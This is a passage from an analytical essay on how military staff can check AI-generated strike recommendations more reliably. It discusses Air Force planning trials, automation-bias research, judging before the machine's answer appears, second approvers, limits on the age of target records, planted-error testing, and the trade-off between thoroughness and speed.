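Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces as well as aircraft. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot details that the software retained. The company behind the best tool had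 reformatted all the data so its algorithm could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

Even so, a large gap in p would matter. If the trial's rates held in general, 1,000 human plans would include 520 invalid ones and 1,000 machine plans only 30. A reviewer who caught 90 per cent of the invalid human plans would still let 52 through, more than the machine would produce without review. A reviewer who caught 90 per cent of the machine's bad plans (d) and rejected 5 per cent of its good ones (f) would remove 27 bad plans and about 48 good ones. That review may not be worth the trouble if a bad plan only wastes fuel, but it is worth it if a bad plan kills people and a rejected good plan can be replaced quickly.

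The argument applies much better to planning than to confirming targets. In these trials, a plan was "valid" if it was a workable way of dealing with the problem in the scenario. A plan could fully meet that standard and still send aircraft to a school if the scenario wrongly labelled the school as a base. Nobody in the trials had to find out whether families had moved into a building.

The trials also show how software can overload the people who check its output. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at five minutes each would take 500 hours, so staff would examine only a few from the top of the list. One lieutenant who began as a sceptic told the Air Force that outputs that were "about 80% solutions" had increased their trust in the system. That trust is reasonable when someone will rework the output as a first draft, but it would be a poor basis for approving targets, because a suggestion that is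 wrong in one respect can be wrong altogether.

A follow-up in May 2026 combined three kinds of tool. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and completed five or six in that time with the software, or about ten minutes each. The important question for review is whether the team noticed as many mistakes in ten minutes as it used to in an hour. Participants' job included testing the software's logic and identifying its limitations, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a September 2026 Air Force release on the latest trial, includes no figures on valid plans or on errors caught.

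### Errors outside the reviewer's evidence

In nearly all of this research, the person had some way to discover that the machine was wrong. Wood and Rebera imagine a security case in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a reviewer who watches the video sees that there is no weapon. How often the reviewer catches this kind of error (d) depends on attention, time and skill, which researchers can vary and measure.

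The aircraft experiments also included rounds that were closer to a shared-data error. In the harder half, the picture could completely hide one of the three identifying features, so the person could not verify the answer. Kahn and colleagues reasonably excluded these rounds from their analysis of automation bias, since no cadet could have seen a hidden feature. Their estimate for the cadets therefore applies only to errors that a careful person could have caught. In the nine-country survey, people relied on the AI slightly more in the harder rounds, where those with AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often.

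Adding reviewers does not help catch errors that come from records they all consult. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and half come from those records, so the reviewers cannot detect them. Three people check each target in turn, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of catching any of the other 50 errors. On average, they would miss one or two of those, along with all 50 that come from the records.

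Nobody has published an estimate of what share of targeting errors are of this kind, and that share greatly affects how much better reviewers could achieve. Suppose reviewers go from catching 69 per cent of visible errors, roughly the cadets' figure, to catching 90 per cent. If a tenth of the 100 errors are in the shared records, wrong approvals fall from about 38 to 19. If half of them are, wrong approvals fall only from about 66 to 55.

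## Procedures for a more reliable check

Serving soldiers have begun to propose changes to how targeting desks work. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, suggests separating the person who finds a target from the person who approves it, hiding the software's confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, and requiring a one-sentence reason for each strike. The Australian Army article in The Cove about the commander with ninety seconds adds five draft procedures for units to try. Neither publication reports a trial, so the evidence for these ideas comes mostly from medicine and laboratory tasks.

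Most of the proposals aim to make people use the evidence in front of them. Shared-data errors need new evidence instead.

### Judging before the machine's answer appears

An analyst who sees a score of 0.94 can make up their mind before looking at the picture. In Talbert's version, the software shows its recommendation immediately and withholds only the score. Researchers have tested a stricter version, in which people give an answer before seeing anything from the machine. At a targeting desk, an analyst would open the drone video without any box or label, type "flatbed truck, possibly a launcher" and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and only then see the software's label.

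The most relevant test of experts is *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to make a provisional diagnosis first. On the findings that experts seldom dispute, those who judged first were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for the others. When the AI was right, those who judged first did slightly worse, with 94 per cent correct compared with 96 per cent.

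Each answer was a yes or a no, so these figures convert directly into the rates at which reviewers reject wrong and valid suggestions. Out of 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, judging first would prevent 4 wrong approvals but reject 18 more valid targets. That is worthwhile only if approving a wrong target is at least four and a half times as bad as rejecting a valid one, which seems true of most buildings in a town. The groups were so small that chance could explain the whole difference. The effect was modest partly because people who had judged first revised only about 5 per cent of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the machine.

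*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found a larger effect among 199 online volunteers, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal. Some could see the AI's suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or asking for it. These obstacles reduced the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent. But on those questions, people chose correctly 49 per cent of the time without AI, 27 per cent with the obstacles and 8 per cent when they simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. The obstacles therefore restored less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

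Judging first also takes time. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 70 doctors, which found no significant difference in overall scores between those who consulted the AI first and those who worked alone first. The AI-first group did 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Working alone first took about a minute longer per case, or 92 seconds once the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions. In this trial the AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so their independent judgement could add little.

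Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis was biased towards what the doctor had typed. A targeting program should therefore store its answer before the analyst enters one, or the two may agree only because the analyst's answer influenced the program's.

Making a first judgment before seeing the AI's may not keep analysts from deferring to it if that judgment is rushed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, participants switched to the AI's 82 per cent of the time if they had been least confident and 36 per cent if they had been most confident. An analyst who has had only five seconds to study a blurred image will probably defer to the AI.

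Showing the score eventually may also help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Talbert's proposal allows for this, since it only delays the score.

### Reasons, read-backs and flags

Requiring a written reason is a remedy for approval by habit. Before authorising a strike, the officer must state in writing why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If they cannot, the strike waits. "The system gave it 0.94" should not count as a reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. If only refusals need an explanation, tired staff have an incentive to approve. Talbert makes the same point about the screen, saying that people will approve a target if approving it takes one click and questioning it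 takes five.

The wording of the question probably matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. So the form could ask, "What else could this be?" The same research found that people often disliked the most effective designs. Staff who find the form annoying may paste in the same answer every time, so an inspector should look for repeated answers.

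Accountability can also make people reject AI suggestions too often. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who worried about how they looked followed the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew it was right 85 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. An officer who expects an inspector to read the reasons might likewise reject good targets to appear independent.

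The spoken read-back described in The Cove takes perhaps 20 seconds. The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about the data, and the commander acknowledges each by name. This should stop a commander from overlooking a warning. However, none of the four items describes what the video shows, and a commander can repeat "point nine four" without judging anything. The read-back also conflicts with hiding the score, unless it comes after the commander has made their own judgment.

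The data flags warn that a recommendation comes from a partner, that the model's training data are of unknown origin, or that someone has recently updated the model. A flag requires more documentation and a later review but does not stop the strike. Staff would probably notice flags, since the West Point cadets in the study by Kahn and colleagues responded to a single line about how much the system had been tested. In a coalition where every recommendation comes from a partner, however, that flag would always be on, and staff would soon disregard it.

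The legal officer's script does more, because its first question is whether evidence independent of the AI can distinguish the target as lawful. The other four questions cover proportionality, the origin of the data, authority under Australian rules, and what the commander would ask if given ten more seconds. In the article's scenario, the legal officer has 30 seconds, or six per question. Lawyers could settle the question of authority before the shift begins, leaving more time for those on independent evidence and proportionality.

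### A second approver

Having different people find and approve a target helps because analysts can become attached to their own discoveries. An analyst who has followed a truck for three hours may want it to be a launcher. Talbert notes that US dynamic targeting already largely separates the two roles, and that a unit with too few staff to do so could use a short break or a second verification instead. The Cove would add another authority for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm, or for recommendations from a partner.

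A second person adds little if they begin by reading the first person's conclusion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a better arrangement, in which two radiologists typically interpret the images independently and disagreements go to arbitration. Under the same arrangement at a targeting desk, the second approver would see the video and the records but not the first approver's decision.

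If each of two independent reviewers catches 70 per cent of visible errors, together they catch 91 per cent. If each also rejects 5 per cent of valid targets and a single refusal rules a target out, the pair will reject nearly 10 per cent of valid ones. Arbitration can recover some of these but takes longer. Real reviewers share training and habits, so the gain is likely to be smaller. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets.

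### Evidence from outside the folder

None of these steps would reliably have revealed the school at Minab to a reviewer who had only the old record. The reviewer also needs a source that does not copy from the targeting database. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The tool always checks the no-strike list, but that list can be out of date, so Palantir sees potential in adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid groups.

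The user chooses the radius, the data and the number of searches. A commander in a hurry could comply by searching only the no-strike list within 50 metres, while a radius of 500 metres would flag almost every building in a town. Phone data would miss most young children. A sensible minimum would include one recent image and one public source, such as a map or business directory, and would require a person to resolve any conflict between these sources and the folder.

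With an age limit on records, the software would disable the "approve" button until someone checked the target again if nobody had confirmed its use within a set period. The period must start when someone last observed the site, because copying or reformatting an old record can make it look new. Suppose 1 in 100 buildings of some type changes use each month. About 11 per cent of year-old records would then be wrong, and a commander who will accept only 2 per cent would need a limit of two months. The limit could be much longer for runways than for houses, which change use more often.

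I know of no experiment that supports a particular limit on the age of target images, but applying one takes only simple arithmetic. The main difficulty would come at the start of a war, when many old targets would need new images at once. Analysts would also have to use each new image to check whether the building is still a military target. If they check only that it is still standing, they will update the date without correcting the error.

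Talbert also notes that software that shows one "best" target may have filtered out the alternatives, leaving the commander nothing to compare it with. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when systems must show competing explanations, other targets or explicit uncertainty. In a training exercise Talbert took part in, an AI system watching hotel cameras lost a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise, and it gave his camera feed a low priority. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage. Reviewers need similar access to material the software ranked low.

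### Testing the reviewers

An instructor can measure how well a desk catches mistakes by planting some in training folders, such as an intercept counted twice, a truck with the wrong label, or a building labelled "barracks" that has a new playground. The score should also count error-free folders that the desk wrongly rejects, since otherwise staff could get full marks by rejecting everything. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, give or take about 13 points. Five planted errors would be too few for a useful estimate.

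Airports do something similar during real work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that they project pictures of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags and use the results to give screeners feedback and measure their performance. Becker and colleagues report that US screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

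Planted cases may also improve detection, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker and colleagues asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding known targets with feedback raised the share of real targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms. In another, detection did not improve for a type of target that was never among the planted ones. Staff who practise only on mislabelled trucks may therefore get no better at noticing schools.

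Armies should keep planted errors out of live queues, because a false target that a reviewer misses could end in a strike unless the software reliably blocks it. Missing a planted gun in an airport X-ray image does no harm, since the gun was never in the bag.

Reviewers also lose skills they do not use. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the fall. US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in 90 days. A similar rule could require targeting staff to validate a set number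 of practice targets each month with the software off.

Gan and Gan also calculate how many errors a weakened team can catch in an emergency. In their numerical example, reviewers who have lost their usual tool catch 21.5 per cent of errors if they tolerate a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, and 50.6 per cent if they tolerate 20 per cent. A commander whose system has just failed could therefore tell staff to reject a target whenever they are unsure, and accept that they will reject one valid target in five.

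Planted errors test only for mistakes that an instructor has thought of. The after-action review in The Cove could find others. For each AI-derived strike, the unit records the model, its confidence, the evidence that staff used to verify the target, and any flags. Higher headquarters then combines the records. The Senate committee's draft would require some of the same data. This review comes too late for the people already hit. It also covers only strikes, so the unit should revisit a sample of refusals to find targets that were wrongly refused. Commanders must not punish reviewers for slowing the queue, or the results will mainly measure how willing people are to object.

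### One truck, checked twice

Suppose software marks a truck in a builder's yard as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.94. Staff have already chosen a weapon and estimated the damage around the truck. The steps below happen in sequence, and their times are illustrative.

| Step | Full check | 90-second check |
|---|---|---|
| The finder judges the video with no label or score showing | 60 s | 15 s |
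| The finder reads the software's label, score, data flags and record dates | 30 s | 5 s, flags and dates only |
| Staff search independent data and get a fresh image | 120 s | 10 s, results of an earlier search only |
| The approver judges the video without the finder's conclusion | 60 s | 10 s |
| A second approver does the same, and they compare answers | 90 s | Dropped |
| The legal officer goes through the script | 90 s | 30 s, first two questions |
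| The approver gives a reason | 30 s, written | 10 s, spoken and recorded |
| Operator and commander do the read-back | 20 s | Dropped |
| The approver looks at the live video again and decides | 20 s | 10 s |
| Total | 8 min 40 s | 90 s |

In the full check, the finder types "truck carrying pipes, confidence 2". The software's label then appears, with a note that developers updated the model last week. A business directory lists the yard as a plumbing supplier. The new image, taken from a lower angle, shows plastic pipes and no launching frame, so the approver refuses. If it had shown a frame and hydraulic legs, the approver would have had good grounds to approve the target.

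In the 90-second check, the finder has the same doubt, and the directory entry appears if the software ran the search in advance. But nobody has time to get another image. The legal officer asks whether the team can identify a lawful target without the AI. It cannot, so the approver must refuse to approve the target, even though the truck might be a launcher.

The short check can therefore still prevent a wrong strike, but only if people reject any target they still doubt, which means rejecting more valid ones too. One garbled radio message can also use up the time for the final look. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that people defer more to machines under stress, which is another reason to do as much as possible before the 90 seconds begin.

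The time needed for the full check is also a reason to cap each desk's hourly workload. One desk can complete six such cases in 52 minutes, which leaves eight minutes of each hour for a break. The cap should count refusals too, because they take as much attention as approvals. When a desk reaches the cap, further targets wait or go to another desk.

A cap of six cases an hour gives people time but does not ensure they use it well. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated longer and, if anything, tended to defer more to wrong AI advice. Commanders would need results from tests with planted errors to know whether the cap is low enough.

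### If the enemy does not wait

Taking nine minutes to check each target may cause an army to lose to an opponent that takes nine seconds. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that AI offers a real advantage to forces that can observe, decide and act faster than their opponents. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025), Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal now with the software company Oracle, expects a war against an equal opponent to overwhelm NATO's targeting staff and wants a system that can handle hundreds of strikes a day.

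General Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a war with China could involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. At 10,000 a day, the cap of six targets an hour per desk would require 70 desks. Staffing each desk with five people per shift, in three shifts a day, would take 1,050 people, about half the size of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. Training that many reviewers would be expensive, but the number alone does not make careful checks impossible.

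Lost time is a harder problem than staff numbers. Deptula recalled that restrictive rules made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. But retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell told the magazine that in 2010 he was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town when fighters attacked an Army convoy. He and the other pilot decided not to bomb because civilians were nearby, and 15 minutes later a gunship with more suitable weapons destroyed the firing positions. Waiting was fairly safe because the enemy fire was doing little damage.

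The value of a longer check depends on what the target can do in the meantime. Suppose software suggests 100 launchers, 10 of them wrongly. The longer check catches three more errors than the short one, but it takes seven more minutes, during which 18 of the 90 real launchers escape. If those 18 then fire on a city, the longer check may lead to more deaths than it prevents. If the 100 targets are warehouses, none escapes and the longer check only takes more staff time.

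Speed also helps less if the enemy can predict what the software will choose. Talbert cites public reports of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from the real weapons and one side lost about half its forces. Few details are available, but a force that fires at every target the software scores highly could use up its missiles on decoys.

One way to answer the objection is to slow only the irreversible steps. Software can find and track the truck, turn a second drone towards it and propose a weapon while people check the target. If the aircraft needs 12 minutes to arrive, a check of 8 minutes 40 seconds adds no delay. Crifasi, in the Modern War Institute article, considers time the most compelling measure of AI in targeting but still wants doctrine to specify when a person must intervene.

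Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, of the US Army War College, would instead have a program adjust the amount of human involvement to the conditions and the risk the commander accepts. This could save time on easy cases, but one of the program's inputs is the confidence score, which can be very high even when there is a shared-data error. The program might therefore reduce the review of a target that needs it. The age of the record and the number of civilians nearby would be safer guides.

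Commanders can also prepare approvals in advance, as Hart recommends. Letting a junior officer on the spot approve strikes saves a radio call, and a person still decides on each target. A single approval for every launcher in a valley removes that individual decision. As a middle course, commanders could have most of the work on a particular launch site done beforehand, including the legal review and an estimate of who is nearby at each hour. The approval could then lapse at 6 a.m. or as soon as a civilian vehicle enters the yard, and the officer would use the 90 seconds to check what had changed.

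Even a 90-second check may take too long against a missile already in flight. Talbert accepts that some safeguards must be relaxed in missile defence and against drone swarms, where a system may have to fire unless an operator stops it. The main danger is shooting down friendly aircraft, as Patriot systems have done, so commanders should switch off automatic fire when they expect such aircraft. The exception should not extend to the missile's launcher, which has a crew and may have people living nearby. Attacking it calls for at least the 90-second check, even when the purpose is defensive.
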